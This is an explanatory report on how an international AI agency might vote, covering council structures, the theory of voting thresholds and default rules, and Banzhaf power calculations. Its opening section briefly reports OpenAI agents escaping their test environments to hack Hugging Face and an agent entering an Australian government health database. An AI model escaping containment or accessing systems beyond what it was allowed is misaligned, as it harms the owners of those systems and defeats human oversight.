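# Voting rules and decision-making power in a proposed international AI agency

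## What would an AI agency have to decide, and who would vote?

Governments would create an international AI agency by treaty and give it some authority over advanced artificial intelligence. Its voting rules would determine which states take part in a decision, how much each vote counts, who can block a proposal, and what happens when no proposal passes. As of December 2026, no agency has power over frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Evidence on how different voting rules work therefore comes mostly from other fields, such as nuclear inspection, chemical disarmament and international finance, and applies only imperfectly to AI.

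The argument for an agency starts from risks that cross borders. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries could not contain them. He named three, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026): catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes two recent incidents. In July, a swarm of autonomous agents from the US company OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Britain's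 AI Security Institute, a government testing body, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Proposals in late 2026

The nearest thing to a governmental proposal for an agency is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed in September. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China, which host most frontier AI development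 and computing capacity.

Two months later, at the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The elements listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot apply such measures alone. None of the listed elements concerns voting. Guterres, then in his last weeks in office, wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

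Britain has chosen a different forum, the G20 group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Both main AI powers belong to the G20, which is an advantage over the September call. But the G20 has no charter, permanent staff or binding votes, so a compact there would most likely be a political promise. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models,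 is most likely a political promise too.

Two UN bodies already exist, and neither can bind a state. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for which Guterres announced 40 nominees from every region (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). In a November speech, Guterres said the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*). That voice does not include a vote, but by Guterres's count, 111 of the countries that took part in the Dialogue had never before joined a discussion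 on AI.

### Plenary, council and secretariat

Treaty organisations with their own inspectors usually have three organs. The plenary includes every member state. The council, a smaller group of member states, takes most decisions between plenary meetings. The secretariat is the permanent international staff, led by a director-general.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements, two of which have a small council alongside the full membership. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear programmes to weapons, had 178 members in 2024 and a 35-member council, the Board of Governors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 members and an Executive Council of 41. Smaller pacts can do without a separate council. New START, the US–Russian treaty on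 nuclear arms, had only a commission of officials from the two countries, who decided by consensus.

The plenary normally decides who belongs to the organisation, who sits on the council, how much the organisation spends and whether to change the treaty. The council supervises the staff and judges whether members comply. The secretariat inspects, measures and reports. Some decisions require two organs to agree. A new IAEA director-general, for instance, needs two thirds of the Board (24 of 35 votes) and then the approval of the plenary.

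Who would vote depends on which organ takes the decision. When the IAEA's Board considers whether a state has broken its obligations, 143 of the 178 members have no vote. The Board cannot punish the state itself, but it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or take military action. The United States and China each hold a veto in the Council.

One important difference between an AI agency and these models is that states would cast the votes, but private companies do most of the frontier work. A government that voted for a limit would still have to enforce it on its own companies, and inspectors would need access to commercial data centres.

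### The vocabulary of voting

The examples below assume a plenary of 100 states with one vote each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | The number of members who must attend before a vote counts | With a quorum of 51, a meeting of 50 can debate but cannot decide |
| Present and voting | Only yes and no votes count; absent and abstaining members drop out | 80 attend, 30 abstain, 26 vote yes and 24 no: the proposal has 52 per cent |
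| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | If all 100 vote, 51 yes votes are enough |
| Supermajority | A required share above one half | A two-thirds rule needs 67 yes votes; 66 fail |
| Blocking minority | A group with just enough votes to stop a decision | Under the same rule, 34 no votes |
| Unanimity | Adoption only when every member votes in favour | 99 yes votes and one abstention fail |
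| Consensus | Adoption without a vote when no member present formally objects | 70 attend and 15 dislike the text but stay silent: it passes |
| Veto | The power of one member to stop a decision alone | 99 vote yes, the veto holder votes no: the proposal fails |
| Reverse vote | A proposal takes effect unless enough members vote against it | If rejection needs 67 no votes, 66 leave the proposal in force |

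A member can have a veto even if the treaty does not mention one. If members have unequal numbers of votes and a decision needs 85 per cent of all votes, any member with more than 15 per cent can block it alone. Consensus also gives every member something close to a veto, but a state has to attend and object openly to use it.

Whether a voting rule counts all members or only those present and voting can matter more than the fraction it requires. Suppose a proposal needs a two-thirds majority and 60 of the 100 member states vote. If the rule counts only members present and voting, 40 yes votes are enough to pass it. If the rule counts all members, the proposal needs 67 yes votes and fails even if all 60 states support it. Small states that do not want to offend a large one will often abstain, which has the same effect as voting no when all members are counted.

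### From the budget to an order to stop

These states would vote partly on matters that the heads of two leading developers raised at the Security Council in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states check one another's commitments. The states would also have to vote on the routine administration that any organisation needs, and on the harsher powers the agency would need to restrain anyone.

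Several of those powers would probably depend on compute, which is the computing capacity (mostly in specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a developer must report a training run, admit inspectors or ask permission. The table lists decisions roughly from routine to grave, and its third column gives the voting rule that seems to suit each one.

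| Decision | Usual organ | Rule it invites | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Plenary, on the council's proposal | A fairly low threshold, because the staff need paying every year; large contributors will ask for extra weight | No money, or last year's budget again if the treaty allows it |
| Admission of members | Plenary | Simple majority or two thirds; a veto would let rivals keep each other out | The applicant stays outside |
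| Technical standards | Council, with expert advice | Consensus, or a majority with an opt-out, a right to escape a new obligation by objecting within a set time | The old standard stands, or none does |
| Compute thresholds | Council, on the secretariat's proposal | A reverse vote or simple majority, because the figures need frequent revision | The old figure stands |
| Inspections | Secretariat, under the council | A reverse vote, so that the target's friends must gather the votes to stop one | Under a reverse vote, inspectors go; under an ordinary vote, they stay at home |
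| Finding of non-compliance | Council | A supermajority, without the vote of the accused | The accused remains in good standing |
| Order to halt work | Council, or a smaller group in an emergency | A supermajority for its gravity, or a fast vote of a few for its urgency | Work continues, unless the treaty already forbids it |
| Amendment of the treaty | Plenary, then national ratification | A high supermajority, because it changes the bargain that states accepted | The treaty stays as it is |

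One voting rule would not suit every decision. A two-thirds vote of the plenary might be tolerable for a budget, but it would be slow for authorizing an inspection, and many governments would consider it too weak a protection against amendments they oppose.

Compute thresholds are hard to classify as either technical or political decisions, because the figure determines whom the agency regulates. A high threshold would cover only a handful of companies in a few countries, so most members could vote for it without subjecting their own developers to regulation. A lower threshold would start to cover developers in those members' countries too, so support may well fall as the threshold does.

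Choosing a voting rule for an order to halt is even harder. Such an order would burden a member more than anything else the agency could do, which is a reason to require a large majority. But the agency may also have less time for this decision than for any other.

### What a deadlock leaves in place

The consequences of a failed vote depend on the default, the rule that applies in the meantime. Suppose a council of 35 decides by a two-thirds majority, so a proposal needs 24 votes. Twenty members want to stop a particular training run and 15 want it to go ahead.

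If the treaty permits training unless the council orders a halt, the motion to halt fails with 20 votes and the run continues. If the treaty bans such runs unless the council licenses them, the motion to license fails with 15 votes and the run never starts. The outcomes differ even though the members, their opinions and the threshold are the same. Any 12 states can keep a training run going under the first default or block one under the second.

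High voting thresholds therefore favour caution about AI only where a ban is already in force. Otherwise, they protect the freedom to develop it. A government that wants to slow AI down should favour a low threshold for halting development and a high one for licensing it, while a government that wants few restrictions should favour the opposite. The parties need to agree on whether development is banned or allowed by default before they can usefully debate percentages.

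Defaults can also weaken over time. As developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, a fixed threshold lets more dangerous systems through each year, so a deadlock gradually loosens the restriction without a vote. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, is a partial parallel. Its members decide by consensus, and if one blocks an update, the old control list stays in place while the technology advances. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the lists.

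No treaty in force bans or licenses frontier AI training, so development continues under whatever national law applies unless states agree to restrict it. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, would reverse this default for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

### Few developers, many exposed

The present default favours the states that an agency would most need to restrain, and they can keep it by not joining. At the September meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, which promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organization, called for shared global governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls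 and any dialogue to rest on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language news report. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, which is some evidence that the two countries will accept commitments they have negotiated themselves, but weak evidence that they would accept commitments from a vote they lost.

A state that joined the agency could later withdraw or stop taking part. The United States withdrew in 2018 from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty's joint commission had not held a session since October 2021, and it cannot make decisions if either country is absent, because it has only two members and decides by consensus.

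Importing states are far more numerous. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at the November summit that small states often get no say in rules that affect them. She proposed that governments be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency as a condition of sale, which would not involve a vote. President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. Importing states have some leverage of this kind, but using it means giving up technology they want, at least for a while.

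The agency's designers have to write one voting rule that covers both groups. If the exposed majority controls the decisions, the United States or China may stay out, leaving the agency to govern states that do little frontier work. If each country has a veto, both have less reason to stay out, but the agency cannot restrain either one without that country's consent.

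## Why do states accept one voting rule and reject another?

Governments have had to choose between majority rule and vetoes every time they founded an international organisation. Most theories of how they choose build on a trade-off that Buchanan and Tullock (1999) described in *The Calculus of Consent*, a book on constitutions first published in 1962.

### Decision costs and exploitation costs

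A group that votes faces two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and concessions it takes to gather enough votes. External costs are the losses members suffer when others outvote them. A higher threshold raises decision costs, because more members must agree and each can hold out for a better deal, but it lowers external costs, because fewer members can be outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock argued that the best threshold minimises the sum of the two. If there were no decision costs, the best threshold would be unanimity.

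Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply this reasoning to states and call the external costs exploitation costs. Trade talks give an idea of how decision costs grow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to a 38 per cent cut, according to Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (The later round also covered more subjects, so numbers explain only part of the delay.)

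The International Bauxite Association, a producers' group, adopted a unanimity rule because Australia feared exploitation. Australia was the only developed country among the founders, and the others accepted the rule to keep it in, according to *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015). The United States and China would be in much the same position in an AI agency, because the other members would need them but could outvote them.

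For these two countries, exploitation would mean being ordered to stop work that their rivals might secretly continue. For Barbados or Kenya, the greater danger is probably deadlock while developers elsewhere carry on. In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, constitution-makers can agree on a threshold partly because they do not know which side of future votes they will be on. Governments negotiating an AI agency would have a fairly good idea which side they would be on, so no single threshold would be best for all of them.

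Posner and Sykes expect lower voting thresholds among states with similar interests and among patient states, which tend to be rich. The United States and China are rich but are rivals, so it is unclear what this implies for AI. Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a total price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote might cost 1 unit and ten votes 100. A state could then stop a decision that would hurt it badly, but it would have to pay. They concede that the idea may be too unusual for states to adopt soon.

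A right to leave also helps protect members from exploitation by a majority without raising the voting threshold. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members can be outvoted than where decisions need unanimity. Such a clause might reassure a small state about joining an AI agency. It would be more dangerous to give an AI power this right, because it could leave just as the agency tried to restrain it.

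### Members, contributions and uncertainty

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) offers a more detailed theory. Rational design theory holds that states build institutions deliberately to serve their own goals, so differences between institutions should reflect differences in the problems states face. Three of the paper's predictions, which it calls conjectures, are about control, which it measures mainly by voting rules.

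| Condition | Predicted effect on control | What it implies for an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| More members | Each member has less | Majority votes without individual vetoes |
| More unequal contributions | Members have more unequal shares | Extra votes, designated seats or vetoes for the United States and China |
| More uncertainty about consequences | Each member has more power to block | Unanimity, consensus or a high supermajority |

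States give up their own veto in a large organisation because they gain from everyone else losing theirs. Koremenos and colleagues cite the European Union, which moved towards majority voting as it grew. They expect large contributors to insist on more control because the institution depends on those contributors. The argument from uncertainty assumes that states are risk-averse, so each wants to be able to stop a decision when nobody knows what it will lead to.

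All three conditions would hold for a near-universal AI agency, and they imply different rules. Suppose that 150 of 190 members vote to lower the compute threshold and the United States votes against. The proposal passes if the number of members determines the rule, and probably fails if contributions do. Now suppose that Kenya is the only opponent. The proposal passes under either rule, but fails if uncertainty has led the founders to require unanimity. The theory does not establish which condition should take priority. Koremenos and colleagues examine each one with the others held constant, and they accept that their conjectures may conflict.

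The argument from uncertainty is also harder to apply to AI, because much of the uncertainty is about the technology itself. A veto only preserves the treaty's default, so a cautious state would want a veto only if the treaty banned dangerous training unless members voted to license it.

States also choose whom to admit, and Koremenos and colleagues expect them to restrict membership when the temptation to cheat is strong, as it may well be with frontier AI. A founding group of five or ten states could function with individual vetoes much more easily than a group of 190, but it would leave most of the countries that AI puts at risk without a vote.

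### Why an outvoted state might not comply

Courts and police can enforce a national constitution, but no comparable authority can make a powerful state obey a vote it has lost. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (working paper 2003, journal article 2006), Maggi and Morelli ask which voting rules could survive without outside enforcement.

In one model, members vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part, and no member knows in advance which proposals it will favour. In an invented example, ten states vote on a series of limits on AI training. A state gains 5 units from each limit it favours and loses 10 from each limit it opposes. With seven states in favour, the supporters gain 35 and the opponents lose 30, a net gain of 5. With six in favour, the supporters gain 30 and the opponents lose 40, a net loss of 10. The best threshold is therefore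 seven of ten.

The trouble is that each of the three outvoted states loses 10 by complying. If one of them cheats, the limit collapses and the cheat loses nothing that day, but the others stop cooperating for good. An outvoted state will therefore comply only if it expects at least 10 units from future cooperation. Let U be the average member's expected gain per decision, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next decision relative to the present one. The state complies if

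10 ≤ δU / (1 − δ).

If each state has an 80 per cent chance of favouring any given limit, independently of the others, U is about 2.2 and δ must be at least 0.82 for states to comply when outvoted. Less patient governments would cheat, so their best workable rule is unanimity, which needs no enforcement in this model because no state ever has to act against its own interest. But all ten states would agree only about 11 per cent of the time, and U would drop to about 0.5.

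A stricter supermajority would make compliance harder. If the rule required nine votes, a lone dissenter would still lose 10 by complying, but the group would pass fewer useful limits, so future cooperation would be worth less and the minimum δ would rise to 0.87. Maggi and Morelli therefore find no reason to compromise between the best majority threshold and full unanimity.

In Maggi and Morelli's model, majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are stable, the organisation takes decisions often, members tend to agree, and winners can compensate losers. Most of these conditions seem unlikely to hold for an order to halt frontier training. Such orders would be rare, the United States and China would often disagree about them, and a government that expects a decisive lead from its next model has little reason to care about later votes. Compensation, such as access to chips or models,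 might help a little. Majority rule would probably be easier to sustain for technical standards, which come up more often and are less burdensome to obey. Maggi and Morelli show that an organisation may do best with unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority voting on the rest. They cite the European Union, which at the time decided most issues by majority but foreign and security policy by unanimity.

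Maggi and Morelli's model fits AI poorly in some respects because it treats members as alike, whereas only a few states host frontier developers. Importing states depend on those few for chips and models, so the United States or China could punish a small country that ignored a vote, but a small country could do little if either of them ignored one. Majority decisions might therefore bind importers in practice but not the AI powers. In a brief discussion of unequal members, Maggi and Morelli suspect that the best rule would sometimes give a veto to the powerful members alone, because these have less to lose if the organisation breaks up. This is a better argument for selective vetoes than national prestige, although they do not prove it.

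Unanimous decisions would not necessarily be self-enforcing either. A halt that prevented a catastrophe would benefit every country, including one that secretly kept training, so a state might vote for the halt and cheat anyway. Maggi and Morelli deliberately leave this kind of free-riding out of their model. To detect it, an AI agency would need inspections even for decisions that all its members supported.

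### The record of 266 organisations

Blake and Payton identified 334 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005 and found the original voting rules of 266. For each of the 266, they recorded the rule for ordinary substantive decisions in the highest organ. About 45 per cent used majority voting (including supermajorities), 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes.

They then estimated how an organisation's features change the probability of each rule. The table gives the rule that each feature makes more likely.

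| Feature | Rule | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with international security | Unanimity | 48 percentage points |
| Deals with economic matters, but is not a bank, fund or commodity body | Unanimity | 36 points |
| Is a bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 points |
| Regulates a commodity | Weighted voting | 30 points |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted voting | 8 points |

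Organisations with more founders are also less likely to require unanimity. For an organisation with none of these features, the estimated probability of unanimity is about 50 per cent with five founders and 25 per cent with 15. With more than 40 founders it is close to zero, and the probability of majority voting exceeds 90 per cent.

Blake and Payton explain the security result by saying that states want to be able to block decisions when their survival may be at stake. In March 2011, for example, Turkey used NATO's consensus rule to stop the alliance's planning for operations in Libya. A global AI agency would deal with security, have many founders and need at least two major powers. In the data, these features are associated with unanimity, majority voting and weighted votes respectively. The security effect is six times the major-power effect, which is some reason to expect the United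 States and China to ask for vetoes before extra votes.

These estimates are only a rough guide for an AI agency. Half of the organisations had fewer than ten founders. The data record one rule for each organisation, so they omit the special rules and smaller councils that would matter most for inspections or an order to halt. They also cover what founders wrote into the treaty, which may differ from how members behave. Many organisations rarely vote, although Blake and Payton argue that the formal rule still matters because opponents give way when they know they would lose.

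The popularity of a rule does not show that it works well. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed people who work at international organisations. According to Forethought's informal literature review, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), respondents rated problem-solving lower where decisions required consensus. They rated it higher where the secretariat was autonomous, where membership was regional, and where diplomats deliberated over the merits. This is only modest evidence against consensus, because the survey measured perceptions and states may choose consensus for the hardest problems.

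### Design or bargaining power?

Sceptics can object that powerful states may simply take the votes they can get, and that the rest may depend on who most needs a deal at the time. Kaya (2015) describes one such case, the International Trade Organization, a postwar body that never came into operation. American planners first proposed equal votes, then switched to weighted votes on the IMF's model when the negotiations went against US priorities. They returned to equal votes once the draft treaty gave them most of what they wanted. No change in the number of members or their contributions explains either reversal.

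A rule that states adopt for passing reasons can also last for decades. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because of decisions the victors made in 1944–45. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge this inertia and set aside the bargaining itself. They argue that states fight over voting rules because the rules affect outcomes, so the results of the bargaining should still follow a pattern.

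Accidents of bargaining would not explain why, in Blake and Payton's data, weighted voting is so much more common in banks and unanimity so much more common in security bodies. Power is harder to rule out. Banks would also have weighted votes if rich states simply got their way, and "unequal contributions lead to unequal control" is nearly the same claim. Power explains the security result less well, since Blake and Payton found no significant increase in weighted voting in security bodies. Still, strong states may not mind unanimity if they can pressure weaker ones in private.

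For an AI agency, the theory seems more useful for identifying what each state will fear than for predicting the final percentages. Kaya's case also suggests that votes are only one way to address those fears, since the United States accepted equal votes when the treaty's text protected its interests. The AI powers might likewise accept less voting power if the agency's treaty listed exactly what it could order them to do, though the shorter that list, the less the other members would gain from their votes.

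## How can control and deadlock be measured?

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its share of the power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal and no member can pass one alone, so the member with 15 per cent has as much power as the member with 48.

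At least one real treaty contained a worse anomaly. From 1958 to 1972, the six members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, took some decisions by weighted vote. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other five countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. Leech (2003) points out in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* that Luxembourg looked heavily over-represented, since it had a quarter of West Germany's votes and about half of one per cent of its population, yet it had no power over these decisions. The negotiators of an AI agency with weighted votes could make a similar mistake, so they would need a way to test a formula before signing it.

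### Counting decisive votes

The most common measure of a member's control is how often its vote would change the result. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed this measure in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*). It is usually named after Banzhaf.

Suppose that every member votes either yes or no. A council of n members can then divide in 2ⁿ ways. The members who vote yes form a coalition, which wins if it has enough votes to pass the proposal. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. If sᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which member i is critical, then

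Banzhaf index of member i = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

The indices of all members add up to 100 per cent, so each one is a share of power. To measure deadlock, the sociologist James Coleman used the share of all divisions in which a proposal passes. If w is the number of winning coalitions,

power to act = w / 2ⁿ.

This figure cannot exceed 0.5 under any rule that prevents two opposing camps from both winning.

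In a hypothetical council of five, A has 40 votes, B has 25, C has 15, and D and E have 10 each. A and B could stand for the United States and China, and the rest for smaller states. The five members can split between yes and no in 32 ways. If a proposal needs more than 50 of the 100 votes, it passes in 14 of them.

| Winning coalitions | Critical members |
|---|---|
| AB, ABD, ABE | A and B |
| AC, ACD, ACE | A and C |
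| ADE | A, D and E |
| ABC, ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE | A |
| BCDE | B, C, D and E |
| ABCDE | None |

A is critical 12 times, B and C four times each, and D and E twice each, which makes 24 in all. A therefore has 50 per cent of the power with 40 per cent of the votes. B and C have 16.7 per cent of the power each, and D and E 8.3 per cent each. B's 25 votes give it no more power than C's 15, because either member can form a majority with A, and without A, each needs all three remaining members. The power to act is 14/32, or 0.44.

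The main alternative is the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often each member's votes complete the majority when members join a coalition one at a time, across all possible orders of joining.

### What a higher threshold does

The next table repeats the count for higher thresholds, and for a council in which each member has one vote.

| Rule | Winning coalitions | Power to act | A | B | C | D | E |
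|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 of 100 votes | 14 | 0.44 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| At least 70 votes | 8 | 0.25 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least 85 votes | 4 | 0.125 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| One vote each, three needed | 16 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One vote each, all five needed | 1 | 0.03 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Raising the threshold makes the shares of power more equal and deadlock more frequent. With more than 50 votes required, A has six times as much power as D. With 85 required, A has twice as much power as D, but 28 of the 32 divisions end without a decision. A has a veto at 70 votes because the other four members have 60 votes in total, and B also has a veto at 85. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2026) finds similar levelling at the IMF, where the US share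 of power falls from 23.3 per cent at a 50 per cent threshold to 2.9 per cent at an 85 per cent threshold.

The levelling helps small states less than it appears to. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) warn in *A Priori Voting Power* that Banzhaf shares only compare members under a single rule, so they cannot show whether a member gains when the rule changes. To measure that, they use Penrose's original measure, which divides sᵢ by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other members can split between yes and no. The result is the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome if all the others vote at random.

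By this measure, A's power drops from 0.75 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 as the threshold rises from a bare majority to 70 and then 85 votes. C's power falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.125. D's power stays at 0.125 throughout, but its Banzhaf share grows from 8.3 to 14.3 per cent because the members' combined power falls. If all five members have equal votes, each has 20 per cent of the power under both majority rule and unanimity, but its probability of casting a deciding vote is 0.375 under majority rule and 0.0625 under unanimity.

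A higher threshold does give D more power to block. Coleman measured the power to prevent action as sᵢ divided by the number of winning coalitions, and the power to initiate action as sᵢ divided by the number of losing coalitions. Between the lowest and highest thresholds, D's power to prevent action rises from 0.14 to 0.5, while its power to initiate action falls from 0.11 to 0.07. Whether a government should welcome this trade-off depends on what it wants from the agency and on the treaty's default.

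### Votes are not coin tosses

All these figures give equal weight to every possible split of the council into yes and no votes, as if each member tossed a coin, but governments do not vote that way. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, object that the indices either ignore what the members want or handle it badly, and that they cannot take account of who controls the agenda. In an AI agency, for example, the secretariat might have the sole right to propose compute thresholds. It would presumably propose thresholds it expected to pass, so fewer votes would fail than the power to act implies, and the secretariat would have considerable influence without having a vote.

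The coin-toss assumption also fits election data poorly. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested it on American and European elections. If people voted at random, the probability that one vote decides an election would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In the data, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, because large electorates produce fewer close results than coin tosses would. These elections had many voters, so they provide little evidence about a council of five governments, but the result is a reason to distrust any forecast that assumes random voting.

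The distortion grows with the size of the body. Random votes in a large group nearly always split close to evenly, so a supermajority almost never forms. A council of five with equal votes and a two-thirds requirement (four votes) has a power to act of 0.19. For a council of 35, which needs 24 votes, the figure is 0.02.

The EU offers a rough check on whether a low probability of passing proposals leads to deadlock. CEPS's *The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma* (2009) gives the probability that a random proposal would pass in the Council of Ministers, where the member governments vote. It was 21.9 per cent with six members and 7.8 per cent with 15, and would be 2.1 per cent with 27 under the Treaty of Nice rules. *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, from the Swedish research institute SIEPS, nevertheless concludes that past enlargements generally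 improved the EU's capacity to decide, since they prompted treaty reforms and more efficient procedures. Read as a forecast, the probabilities would instead mean near-paralysis.

Defenders of the indices reply that these measures describe the rules, not the politics. Leech quotes Shapley and Shubik, Banzhaf, and Coleman all drawing this distinction. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) found that the UN Security Council's rules left it nearly immobilised, but wrote that such an analysis could not by itself predict behaviour. Leech adds that people designing a constitution have good reason to ignore current alliances. Otherwise they might give France fewer votes because it tends to side with Germany, and they would have no principle for deciding how many votes a new member should get.

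Some experimental evidence supports this narrower claim. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, volunteers bargained over votes in supervised online chat rooms designed to keep out other political influences as far as possible. Two standard indices matched the power that blocks of votes gave their holders, but the blocks' shares of the total vote did not.

The reply seems right for comparisons between rules. Luxembourg's vote had no effect whatever its diplomats did, and B gains nothing from its extra ten votes under a bare majority. But the reply also implies that a power to act of 0.25 does not mean a quarter of real proposals would pass. The standard formulas also do not allow for abstention. Felsenthal and Machover note that, for this reason, scholars have nearly always misstated the Security Council's rule, treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto when it does not block a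 resolution.

### When members vote together

Alliances are easy to add to the model once someone specifies them. Suppose that D and E depend on A for chips and always vote as it does. The council then has three independent voters: a bloc with 60 votes, B with 25 and C with 15. Their votes can combine in eight ways.

| Votes needed | Power to act if all five are independent | Power to act with the bloc | Bloc's share of power | B's share | C's share |
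|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| At least 70 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| At least 85 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Under a bare majority, A now decides everything, although its formal share of the votes is still 40 per cent and the treaty has not changed. At a threshold of 70 votes, A's bloc needs either B or C. At 85, it needs only B, so C's support is irrelevant, whereas C had 14.3 per cent of the power at that threshold when the members voted independently. The highest threshold therefore protects B, the second AI power, from A's allies, but it does not protect C from a deal between A and B.

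The bloc also reduces deadlock at every threshold, because D and E no longer withhold their votes to get what they want. An alliance can have the opposite effect if its members must agree among themselves first. If A, D and E voted yes only when all three wanted a proposal, and otherwise voted no together, the power to act under a bare majority would fall from 0.44 to 0.125. Coleman made the general point that coalitions can raise or lower a body's power to act, depending on how restrictive their internal rules are.

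Rivalry between the AI powers would matter at least as much. Suppose instead that A and B always oppose each other, while C, D and E vote independently. Of the 16 possible divisions, six pass a proposal under a bare majority, and A supports the proposal in five of those six. If 70 votes are required, a proposal passes only when A, C, D and E all vote in favour, which happens in one division, and if 85 are required, no proposal passes.

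## What would happen if every state had one vote?

If all 193 UN members joined an AI agency with equal votes, the United States and China would each have about 0.5 per cent of the voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index, the same as Barbados. If every member voted, a simple majority would take 97 votes and a two-thirds majority 129. The two countries would need 63 other states to vote with them to block a two-thirds decision.

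If states voted at random, a proposal would pass half the time under a simple majority rule and about twice in a million votes under a two-thirds rule. In practice, states in the UN often vote in large groups, and many resolutions pass easily.

### Sovereign equality

The usual argument for equal votes rests on sovereign equality, the principle that states have the same legal standing whatever their size or wealth. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on this principle, and Article 18 gives each member of the General Assembly one vote. But the principle does not strictly require equal votes. The Charter also gives five states permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council, so its drafters evidently thought legal equality allowed for unequal voting power.

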